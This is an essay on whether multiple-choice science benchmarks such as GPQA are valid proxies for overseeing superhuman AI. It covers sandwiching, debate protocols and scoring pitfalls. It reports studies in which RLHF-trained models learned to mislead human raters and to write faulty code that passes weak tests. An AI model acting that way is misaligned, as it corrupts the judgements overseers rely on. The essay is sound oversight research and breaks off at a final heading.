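# Whether closed-form expert science questions are valid proxies for superhuman oversight problems

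## The oversight problem and the questions used to study it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task, and the term also covers the methods proposed for doing so. Most of these methods give the supervisor some help. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The judge is usually a person, though a weaker AI model can take the role. Researchers often test these methods on hard exam-style questions, many of them in science, that experts can answer but other people can't. Success on such questions is evidence about supervising a superhuman system only to the extent that the experiment resembles that situation.

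### When people cannot tell good output from bad

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the second model gives it. Training optimises only the predicted score. Correctness should rise with it if raters can recognise correct work, but if they can't, a model can get the same score with work that merely looks correct to them.

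Wen and colleagues measured how far approval and correctness can diverge. They trained a small language model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers, then gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. After RLHF on a general reward model built from public chat ratings, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. A programming version of the experiment had a similar result. Students checked each program with a couple of simple tests, and the trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed those tests.

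The models were small and the evaluators were short of time (the correct answers came from readers without a time limit), so this demonstrates the mechanism in a case where raters mostly lacked time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell list other limits on raters, namely biases, missing domain knowledge and limited capacity to work a problem through, and they allow for questions that need deeper expertise than any human has. They also point out that the system need not intend to deceive, since one trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate best.

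### Sandwiching

Wen and colleagues could count the wrong approvals only because they had an answer key. Suppose an AI system explains a disease in a way that no living biologist can assess, and a panel of biologists accepts the explanation after hearing a debate. Nobody can check whether the panel was right, so nobody can tell whether the debate helped the biologists recognize a correct explanation or persuaded them to accept a wrong one.

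*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave a different reason why direct study was hard. Systems that broadly exceed human abilities did not yet exist, and oversight methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome for the systems of the time. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the missing answer key becomes more of a problem because people can grade fewer of the models' outputs.

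Sandwiching is the usual way round this. Researchers choose a task on which somebody does know the truth, and they keep that knowledge from the people doing the supervising. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed the design, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified form of it the following year. The name comes from the position of the model, whose ability lies between that of two groups of people:

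- The **non-expert** understands the task and wants to do it well, but lacks some skill or knowledge and so cannot do it, or check the model's work on it, without help.
- The **model** has most or all of the skill needed but does not reliably use it to give good answers.
- The **expert** can judge the work properly, takes no part until the end, and then grades the result.

The non-experts are not allowed to consult the experts, even through written materials, because supervisors of a superhuman system would have no experts to consult. They work with the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then compare the outcome with what careful expert supervision would have produced, and if it falls short, the researchers change the method and start again. The researchers ultimately want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them.

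Bowman and colleagues also allowed researchers to use recorded answers (ground-truth labels) in place of expert grading when the task is a multiple-choice test. This makes experiments far cheaper, but they acknowledge that it also removes the comparison with the best supervision an expert could have given.

Oversight studies don't have to use closed-form questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the non-expert overseer but uses a task without this kind of answer key. A user with little software experience has to get a model to write a requirements document that matches what the user really wants. The paper measures success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

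### A closed-form question, and how a trial runs

A closed-form question has a single correct answer that its author fixed in advance, and usually the person answering picks from a short list. An invented and very easy example is "Which of these solutions in water, all of the same concentration, has the highest pH: (A) sodium chloride, (B) ammonium chloride, (C) sodium acetate or (D) acetic acid?"

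The answer is C. Acetate ions take hydrogen ions from water and leave the solution slightly alkaline, while ammonium ions give hydrogen ions away and leave it slightly acidic. A chemistry student sees this at once, but someone who has never studied chemistry can rely only on the names, which are misleading because ammonia is a familiar alkaline cleaner and acetate is related to vinegar.

To run a debate on this question, the researcher hides the label and assigns one AI system to argue for C and another to argue for B. The system defending B can point out that ammonia is a base and that acetate comes from an acid. Both statements are true, and to a lay judge they seem to settle the matter. Its opponent can reply that ammonium is ammonia that has already picked up a hydrogen ion, so it can only give the ion back. The judge reads the exchange, picks an answer and states their confidence, and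 the researcher compares the answer with the label.

One verdict means little, since between two options a coin is right half the time. The researcher therefore repeats the trial over many questions and judges, and also finds out how often similar judges are right with no help. Say, with invented figures, that lay judges score 55% unaided and 70% with debate, and that experts score 85%. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between unaided and expert performance that the protocol closes:

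(70 − 55) / (85 − 55) = 0.5

By these numbers, debate has closed half the gap. This calculation requires the labels, which are reliable because chemists agree about pH.

### The inference and its two parts

Researchers run such trials to test the inference that a protocol which helps lay people judge expert answers will also help experts judge superhuman answers. Cotra gave the reasoning in an appendix. If the same tools worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, and nobody had built the experts' knowledge into the tools, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when models went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. Her argument covers only that small step. Bowman and colleagues were also guarded, and wrote that success would show the techniques to be adequate "at least in some important ways".

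The inference rests on two claims, and either can be false while the other is true.

One assumption is that the tasks are alike. A lay judge of the pH question and a future supervisor must both decide whether to believe a capable and untrustworthy system on a matter they cannot check themselves. But much of what a superhuman system produces may look nothing like a list of four options. Bowman and colleagues called their multiple-choice setting "relatively unrealistic". They added that such questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect had some training on the format. They expected oversight to matter most when a model does something substantially different from what it was trained to do. One reader who commented on Cotra's post thought that even health advice, her main example, was too easy a case, because people largely agree on the standards for judging it and will not agree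 on the standards for everything an AI system might do.

The other claim is that the gap between a lay person and a chemist resembles the gap between a chemist and a superhuman system. Of the shortcomings that Irving and Askell list, the pH question mainly tests missing domain knowledge, and a person could learn that knowledge in an afternoon. The size of the gap also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the abilities of both the overseer and the system overseen, so success across one gap does not show that oversight would succeed across a larger one.

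A mismatch in the gap between judge and debater need not make the method look better than it is. Irving and Askell suspect, though they call this only an intuition, that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of judges below it. If so, the same protocol could fail in an experiment with lay judges but work well with scientists as judges. However, a superhuman debater might find weaknesses in those scientists that present systems never find.

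Either claim can hold without the other. An ordinary programmer judging a long, disputed design document by a senior engineer faces something like the right task, but the gap in ability is only between two humans. A question about a chemical property that no chemist can yet predict, but that a laboratory will measure next year, has the familiar closed form but may come closer to the right gap.

### Four kinds of validity

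People who design psychological and educational tests have long argued about this sort of inference, and their vocabulary is useful here. Anka Reuel introduces it to AI researchers and policy people in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*. *Measurement to Meaning*, the paper she presents there (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), explains it more fully. The right-hand column below applies the definitions to oversight.

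| Kind of validity | Question for any test | Question for an oversight experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the questions cover the kinds of output that supervisors will have to judge? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome? | Does a protocol that helps here also help in other supervision that someone can grade? |
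| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract quality that its makers have in mind? | Do judges score higher because they supervise better, or for some other reason, such as a knack for ruling out badly written options? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Does the protocol still help with other judges, other tasks and wider gaps? |

(Salaudeen and colleagues have a fifth kind, consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test.)

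On their account, a test's validity depends on the claim someone bases on it, so the same test can support one claim but not another. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." We can therefore judge whether closed-form science questions are valid only after stating what they are supposed to show. It takes fairly modest evidence to support the claim that debate helps lay people with multiple-choice chemistry, and much more to support the claim that it will help chemists supervise a superhuman system.

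Salaudeen and colleagues also explain how to support a claim about something that is hard to measure directly. Measuring it directly, in the setting the claim is about, is still best. If that isn't possible, a researcher can show that the score predicts it, or predicts an established standard for it. If neither can be shown, the argument has to rely on an abstract quality that cannot be measured directly. It then needs construct validity and an explicit map, which they call a nomological network, of how that quality relates to other qualities and to things one can observe. They say that in AI evaluation this network often doesn't exist.

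Oversight research is in this last and weakest position because nobody can measure how accurately experts judge superhuman answers. Researchers therefore infer from lay accuracy on chemistry questions that the protocol can expose errors in general, and from this that it would help experts judge superhuman answers accurately. The argument depends mostly on the protocol's general ability to expose errors, which is the part researchers understand least.

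External validity bears most directly on the two claims. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two forms that matter for AI: whether a test still works on a different type of subject, and whether results hold outside artificial laboratory conditions. The two claims roughly fit these forms, since replacing lay judges with experts and experts with superhuman systems changes the type of subject, and moving from exam questions to real work changes the conditions from artificial to natural.

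### Two uses of one question set

A set of hard science questions can measure what a model can do or serve as a testbed for oversight, and people often confuse the two uses. The best-known case is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel notes that its makers built it to study scalable oversight. Yet when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning, as other developers have done with their own models. Reuel doubts the label because the questions cover only three fields, offer fixed options and do not necessarily test reasoning. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

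Those questions have different answers for the two uses. An ability test scores the model's own answers, while an oversight experiment scores the judge's answers, which reflect both the judge and the protocol. If a model has memorised the correct options, its score can't support a claim about its reasoning. Memorisation does much less harm to a debate experiment, because the researcher assigns each system a side and the judge still doesn't know which is right. A lay judge who happens to know chemistry spoils an oversight experiment but has no effect on the model's own score. Much of the published criticism of science benchmarks concerns their use as measures of ability, so it applies to oversight research only where the fault also affects what the judge can know or how reliable the label is.

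## How multiple-choice exams replaced open-ended advice in oversight experiments

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal for sandwiching used health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, as its main example and did not call for exams. Cotra thought GPT-3 could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, because it had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies. It didn't do so by default, because it continued any text in the style of a random internet user. She wanted researchers to find out how people who had less medical information than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

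### The tasks Cotra wanted

Cotra asked for fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. By her own test, a task is fuzzy if a simple program can't score the output well enough to train a model on the scores. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was therefore of little use to her. It plays moves that top players might not recognise as good, but its developers could train it without anyone judging the moves because the rules of Go determine who won. Health advice has no such rules, so developers have to rely on people's ratings. Cotra also ruled out tasks for which a dataset already demonstrated the right behaviour, and she wanted the finished model to be useful.

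Cotra's candidate projects included code supervised by people who can't program, and translation between English and French supervised by people who barely know one of the languages. They also included long answers to economics or physics questions, supervised by people who know very little about the subject. So she did consider expert science questions, but ones that require essay answers.

Matching the results of expert supervision counted as success only if the researchers also met other conditions. The non-experts' procedure could not draw on the researchers' own knowledge of the field. Supervision should not take much more work if the model became 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer. After training, the researchers had to look for lying and other faults in the model and remove them. The closest precedent Cotra knew was an OpenAI project that had used human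 ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own, but the raters could still judge them, so the project had not reached the situation she cared about.

Cotra considered a narrower programme of getting language models to answer questions honestly. She thought this reasonable but did not adopt it, because it would have excluded work like the coding project and she worried that it would draw researchers towards lies that people can detect fairly easily.

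### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues first tried to show only that suitable tasks existed, meaning tasks that careful people do badly alone but much better with a model's help. In Cotra's design, non-experts train the model, but here they could only talk to a finished chat assistant. The researchers argued that success under this restriction would be almost as good evidence as success with training. They also used recorded answers in place of experts.

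The researchers chose two sets of four-option questions. MMLU comes largely from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams, and many of its questions need specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY tests comprehension of texts about 5,000 words long, mostly stories. An educated reader can answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so the researchers made participants short of time by allowing only five minutes.

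Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers discarded one person's results from each group because both had beaten the model without help, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. One had scored 84% on MMLU, against 57% for the other four, and the other had scored 89% on QuALITY, against 49%. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought these two were just unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

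The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. It was unreliable, and participants read in their instructions that people who simply asked it for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right, and that it was very unlikely to contradict itself after a mistake. Participants could reset the conversation to clear such mistakes. They then chose an option, stated their confidence and saw the correct answer.

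| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The best prompting method sampled 20 pieces of reasoning from the assistant and kept the one that a second model rated highest. The vote gave more weight to confident answers.)

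People using the assistant scored much higher than either they or the assistant did alone. Bowman and colleagues did not calculate the performance gap recovered, but from their figures it works out to about 55% on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY for individuals. The MMLU figure is uncertain because it relies on a 90% expert score, which is only what the test's makers assumed a committee of specialists would get. With four people per task, one unusual participant could change any of these numbers.

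The results for confidence are less encouraging, because on MMLU the assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, a larger rise than in accuracy. On 84 of the 100 questions the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were right. In one example from the paper, the participant had to identify which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant sensibly turned options into separate true-or-false questions and reset the conversation between them. The assistant denied, with plausible supporting detail, that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work, and the participant chose "democratic" when the recorded answer was "authoritarian".

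Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results did not justify using this method to oversee more capable systems. Besides the false confidence and the artificial, familiar format of the questions, they gave these reasons:

- Participants saw the right answer after each question. In real oversight people must decide for themselves when their method is reliable enough to use. (Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so the participants probably learned little from the answers.)
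- By dropping the two best participants, the researchers made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant doesn't help.
- Conversation draws out only what the model will say when someone asks. It may hold more knowledge than that, and nobody used the participants' answers to train it further.

### What the overseer no longer had to do

A person who supervises a model's health advice has to find out whether its claims are true and also convey what they want, such as how much risk the patient will accept and which treatments the patient could keep up. An MMLU question comes with the goal fully specified, so the overseer only has to find the option that meets it.

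Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment, also wrote a post about a faster variant of sandwiching, and a commenter there described this loss well. The commenter found sandwiching interesting because a person had to get information about their goal into an AI system, even one more competent than themselves. They thought debate avoids part of that difficulty because it suits multiple-choice questions and not "high-dimensional 'essay questions'".

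A reader of Cotra's proposal had made a similar point using the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but knows no law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The reader thought that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract, and that people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it. The reader had seen the same problem between product designers and engineers, and gave 80% odds that nobody would solve sandwiching in a way that carries over between fields without major conceptual progress on alignment.

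Cotra replied that people had put little effort into the problem so far, so nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. Another commenter thought that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. A year of study is too expensive in ordinary business, but AI assistance might one day provide the equivalent cheaply.

One of the sample questions in Bowman and colleagues' paper is also about a contract. A widower sells farmland on condition that later owners build only single-family houses, on plots of at least two acres, and the participant has to identify the type of legal provision. The participant asked the assistant to define the answer options and correctly chose "negative covenant". This is a fair test of whether a layperson can get legal knowledge out of a model. But the participant never had to consider whether the clause would give the widower what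 he wanted, or whether he had forgotten to mention something.

The reader who gave the lawyer example was worried in large part about forgotten requirements. Someone who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator presumably also wants one that nobody can turn into a bomb, but may not know enough to ask. The reader argued that most of what people value similarly seems too obvious to state until something goes wrong. A closed-form question can't test whether an overseer would notice such an omission.

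The participants' notes also give some reason to expect worse results on open-ended work. Several found it helpful to ask about each answer choice separately, which they could do only because the choices were listed. On QuALITY, they found the assistant better at factual questions than at questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things. These remarks come from a handful of people using a 2022 model, so they are weak evidence, but they fit what the critics would predict.

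### Adding a conflict of aims by hand

Experiments with people are slow. Bowman estimated that even a simple task would take a participant tens of minutes per question, and that a study large enough to give clear numbers would usually take several weeks to set up. His faster variant is artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately weakened language model replaces the non-expert. For example, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones on an exam question, or a model that can read only short texts could question one that can read long texts. Once the setup works, researchers can try a new protocol in a few hours.

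The substitution revealed a problem with experiments in which the two models differ only in ability and the stronger one gives the best answers it can. The weaker model should simply ask for the answer and accept it, because checking gains it nothing. Such experiments don't test oversight, so Bowman thought researchers might have to introduce a conflict of aims deliberately.

Debate assigns one system to argue for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues counted this in its favour, since even a normally helpful model then gives the judge capable, misleading arguments. However, debate restricts researchers to protocols in which the systems argue against each other. For his pair of short-text and long-text models, Bowman suggested telling the weaker model that the other was not always trustworthy, but he expected this to be brittle.

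A commenter proposed using chess instead. A weak player would take advice from an expert program that researchers had altered to give bad advice some of the time, perhaps by recommending a random move or a move from another program trained to lose in subtle ways. The researchers could then set the amount of bad advice exactly. The commenter admitted that this more or less reduced the problem to learning from a noisy signal. Bowman couldn't tell whether that problem was hard in a way specific to alignment.

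The same doubt applies to the 2022 experiment. Its participants did gain from checking, scoring about ten points above the assistant's best result. But the assistant had been trained to help, and nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to mislead anyone. The paper acknowledges that its tests were relatively weak at showing misalignment in the relevant sense. It treats the higher joint score of people and assistant as initial evidence of some misalignment, because the assistant evidently had knowledge that it didn't use when asked directly. This is close to Cotra's complaint about GPT-3, but very different from a system that works against its supervisor.

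### Why researchers accepted the exchange

This kind of conflict is easy to create with closed-form questions because they come with wrong options for a debater to defend. With a contract or health advice, somebody would first have to write a bad version and get experts to agree that it was bad.

Objective scoring matters even more, since approval can rise while correctness does not. The reader who gave the lawyer example thought that any project that measured its success only by human approval was "doomed". The participant who chose "democratic" was satisfied with the assistant's account, and other lay people probably would have been too, but the label showed at once that the answer was wrong.

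Cotra's experts could also have caught this error. On a fuzzy task, though, it may be unclear whose judgement should count as expert. One commenter imagined lay overseers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support abortion rights. If a method leads the overseers to train a model that gives the experts' answers, it counts as a success under sandwiching, but the overseers would have good reason to object.

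Exams also made the work feasible. About 20 months after Cotra's post, a commenter who admired it could find little sandwiching research, and suspected that few people wanted to handicap their models for the sake of understanding. Because the questions and answers already existed, Bowman and colleagues needed ten paid participants and no experts. They could also compare their results with other work. They tested the assistant alone on the full question sets and took expert figures from earlier publications. Others had already tried short debates on QuALITY under a roughly similar time limit, and the debates had not helped the judges. Two teams studying health advice would each need their own doctors and standard of good advice, so their percentages might not be comparable.

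Bowman and colleagues meant the simplifications to be temporary. They expected research to go fastest if it started with them, and wanted to remove them as it became clearer which techniques showed promise. This makes the exam a first filter, which seems reasonable for methods that help people find out what is true. If a protocol can't help a layperson choose among four options, it probably won't help them with a contract either. But the exam is an unsuitable filter for methods that help people work out and express what they want, like the 2026 work on requirements documents for software. Such a method wouldn't improve people's answers to a question that already states the goal, so researchers who relied on exams alone might discard it.

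## GPQA, a set of science questions built for oversight research

Bowman and colleagues had to take their questions from other people's tests, which were made for other purposes, and for MMLU they had only an assumed expert score. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Samuel Bowman created with seven others, came out in 2023 with measured scores for both experts and non-experts.

The GPQA paper says that the difficulty of its questions should make realistic oversight experiments possible, and expresses the hope that these will help experts "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) quotes these words and then criticises them. David Rein, GPQA's first author, gave a similar reason in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He had been wondering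 how anyone could stay confident in the results when a model does work that would take a person a long time or needs expertise the person lacks. He called this a major motivation for GPQA, and it led him to start testing AI systems.

### How the makers wrote and checked the questions

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes GPQA as 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. An expert in the field wrote each question. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it, the writer revised it once, and then a third expert tried it. Three highly skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access.

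Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes an example question about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, on its *GPQA Diamond* page. The task is to choose which of four mitochondrial proteins a father is least likely to pass on a mutation in. Children rarely if ever inherit mitochondria from their fathers, but the cell makes three of these proteins from genes in its nucleus, which come from both parents. Only NADH dehydrogenase 2 has its gene in the mitochondria, so that is the answer. Someone who looks up mitochondrial inheritance may conclude that a father can't pass on a mutation in any of the four. They can find each gene's location online, but only if they realise that it matters.

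Non-experts chose the recorded answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though they spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Experts other than the question's writer chose the recorded answer 65% of the time.

An expert who disagrees with the recorded answer may have found a fault in the question or may simply have made a mistake. The makers read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. Crediting the experts with those questions raises their score to 74%:

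65 + (35 / 4) ≈ 74

The other 26% is a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes that experts didn't acknowledge. Agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound either, since an expert can pick the recorded option for a wrong reason. One physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but these operators describe what a process such as noise does to a state, so a state doesn't have any. The question also contained a wrong coefficient. The first expert to check it blamed their own carelessness, said that a solver could have found the answer by elimination, and liked the question. The next expert noticed the wrong wording, but by then the single round of revision was over. The label was still usable because the intended option could be recognised from general properties that a valid answer must have, as a physicist told the makers after publication.

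This checking was expensive. The makers paid experts almost $100 an hour on average, and the set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. A rough budget is two hours per question, with half an hour for writing, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each outsider. Recruiting was also difficult because most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and don't need the money.

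### The Diamond questions

Most developers and testers use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified if both checking experts chose the recorded answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. In addition, no more than one of the three outsiders could have answered it correctly.

People often attach the wrong human scores to this subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders on the 198 questions. But the 65% comes from all the questions collected, before any were filtered out. On Diamond, the checking experts score 100% by construction once they get credit for clear mistakes. The outsiders can't have scored more than 33%, because at most one in three was right on any question. A score of 80% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that a model has more scientific knowledge than the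 experts who checked those questions.

Some questions will have qualified for Diamond because three outsiders happened to guess badly, and a new group would do a little better on those. New judges could therefore beat the original outsiders without any help from an oversight protocol, so researchers need to test unaided judges again instead of relying on the published score. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, which measures AI capabilities, describes a similar effect in the interview with Rein. If researchers pick tasks because current models do badly on them, later models are likely to improve sharply on those tasks, partly through regression to the mean.

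### Calculating the performance gap recovered

In general form, the performance gap recovered is

(P − W) / (S − W)

where W is the accuracy of the unaided judges, P their accuracy with the protocol, and S the accuracy of the experts. Suppose a protocol raises outsiders to 55% on GPQA. With W = 34, the result depends on which expert score the researcher uses:

- With S = 65, it is (55 − 34) / (65 − 34) = 21 / 31 ≈ 0.68.
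- With S = 74, it is (55 − 34) / (74 − 34) = 21 / 40 ≈ 0.53.

The judges did equally well in both cases. The lower figure comes from counting experts as correct on questions where they acknowledged a mistake, so it's better for measuring whether judges match careful expert supervision. The higher figure comes from comparing the judges with experts who answer once and can't reconsider. On Diamond, with S = 100 and W = 33, the same 55% would recover only about 0.33 of the gap. A paper that reports a single figure should therefore specify which questions and expert score it used.

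Using the published value of W can also be misleading. A debate usually gives the judge two options, while the outsiders' 34% comes from questions with four. Combining P = 55 from a two-option debate with W = 34 would give 0.68, even though the judges did barely better than chance. The outsiders also had web access. Judges without it might start lower, and part of their improvement would then only make up for not having a search engine. To avoid both problems, researchers should measure W on the same questions as P, with the same options and tools.

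### GPQA scores and general ability

Ren and colleagues investigated whether well-known safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 ordinary ability tests, in areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that gives the models the most widely spread scores. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

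GPQA, classed as a scalable oversight benchmark, had a correlation of 77.7% with the capability score and 77.2% with the computing power used to train the models. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8% with the capability score, meaning the more capable models were generally more sycophantic.

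By this measure GPQA is an ability test. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could train a larger model, get a better GPQA score and present it as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Current practice supports their classification, since the research organisation Epoch AI includes GPQA Diamond among the 59 benchmarks it uses to calculate an index of general capability.

The finding is a good reason not to treat a model's own GPQA score as evidence that people can supervise it. It doesn't count against GPQA as a testbed, because the correlation was measured on models answering alone, not on judges. Sandwiching even needs such a correlation, because if more capable models did no better on the questions, lay judges would have no reason to consult them.

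Ren and colleagues also claim more broadly that many oversight methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of getting better answers to exam questions. This is a fair criticism of some possible experiments. Suppose judges reach 60% accuracy with one model's help and 80% with its successor's, under the same protocol. The better model may account for the whole gain. A control group that sees only the model's final answer can settle this, because the protocol's contribution is whatever accuracy it adds beyond that group's score. On GPQA, however, the control group would now answer almost every question correctly, which leaves the protocol little room to improve accuracy.

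### What changed when models reached 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% at GPQA's release, five points above the outsiders. On Diamond, Vals AI's table lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 50%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) at 95%. By 1 September 2026 the table had 26 models above 90%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest score on LLM Reference's *GPQA* page is 96.4%, which Epoch AI measured for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the following month, and thezvi's list of benchmarks from its launch charts, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, does not include GPQA.

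A model that scores 96% gets about eight of the 198 Diamond questions wrong, and a judge who knows no science and copies its answers gets the same eight wrong. With S = 100 and W = 33, copying alone recovers 94% of the gap. With the published scores of 65 and 34, it recovers 200%, so the formula no longer measures anything useful.

So if the model is trying to help, a protocol can improve the judge's verdict on only about eight questions, and even a very good protocol would be hard to recognise from so few. If a protocol corrected four of the eight and made no correct verdict wrong, it would halve the errors. But if a protocol changed four verdicts at random, each equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve or all four would get worse one time in eight.

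Errors in the answer key also matter more as judges' scores rise. labindex, an unsigned site that collects benchmark data, relays an estimate by Epoch AI that about 5–10% of Diamond questions are invalid, which would be 10 to 20 questions. The estimate is second-hand but plausible given how the makers chose the questions, since two experts can agree with a mistaken writer. Ten bad labels make little difference when judges score 55% and miss 89 questions, but they could account for every miss when judges miss only eight. A protocol that led the judge to the scientifically correct answer on a mislabeled question would lose marks.

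A model can score 96% even if 5–10% of the questions are invalid, because an invalid question can still have a recognisable intended answer, like the one about Kraus operators. Above the level at which the answer key is reliable, a rising score may mean that the model is getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. The model may also have seen the questions and answers during training. In either case, the extra accuracy does not show that the model is better at science, and researchers testing oversight would not want a protocol to reward it.

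#### Telling the model to argue for a wrong answer

Researchers can restore most of the difficulty by assigning the model a side. If the model argues for the wrong answer in a random half of the trials, a judge who always trusts it will be correct only half the time. To do better, the judge must again tell good arguments from bad ones, and a helpful protocol has plenty of room to improve the judge's accuracy. Debates on GPQA assign sides in this way.

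In a debate experiment, a high GPQA score is an advantage for the debaters. A model that usually knows the answer can argue well for it, and probably also knows which facts to leave out when it has to argue for a different one. But the judge must not know the answers, which rules out the latest models, although researchers can use older or smaller ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, scores 44% in Vals AI's table. If it judged a debate between models that score 96%, the gap would be 52 points, wider than the 31 or 40 points between GPQA's non-experts and its experts.

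However, assigning the model a side makes the experiment more artificial. The researcher tells the model to defend a wrong answer that a question writer made up. A supervisor also has to catch errors that a model makes by itself, and those may look different.

#### Keeping only the questions on which models disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses errors that models make without being instructed to. It pairs strong models and keeps only the questions they answer differently, so at least one model must be wrong on each. Besides GPQA, it uses SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam that need no images. After filtering, 620 cases remain across two pairs of models.

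This gives the judge a dispute to settle, and copying one model no longer guarantees a high score. But the filter throws out every question on which both models make the same mistake. A supervisor who compares two models gets no warning in those cases, so accuracy on the remaining questions could make supervision look safer than it is.

The filter also leaves very few GPQA questions when models are this accurate. Two models that each miss eight Diamond questions can disagree on at most 16. I expect many of those to have bad labels or ambiguous wording, since two well-informed answerers are likely to disagree on such questions.

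#### Writing harder questions

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports a top score of about 64% on SuperGPQA as of late 2025, and 20–40% for leading models on Humanity's Last Exam. Once models master a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with harder sets like these. Rein describes this cycle in his interview and counts GPQA as one of his own contributions to it.

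Harder questions pose a problem for oversight research because fewer people can answer them, and so fewer can check their labels. GPQA used well-paid experts in the right field, yet they agreed with the recorded answer only 65% of the time. Filtering made the labels more reliable but left Diamond with fewer than half as many questions as the main set. A set that only a handful of specialists can answer would probably lose an even larger share of its questions to filtering, or keep more bad labels.

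### Four features that GPQA holds fixed

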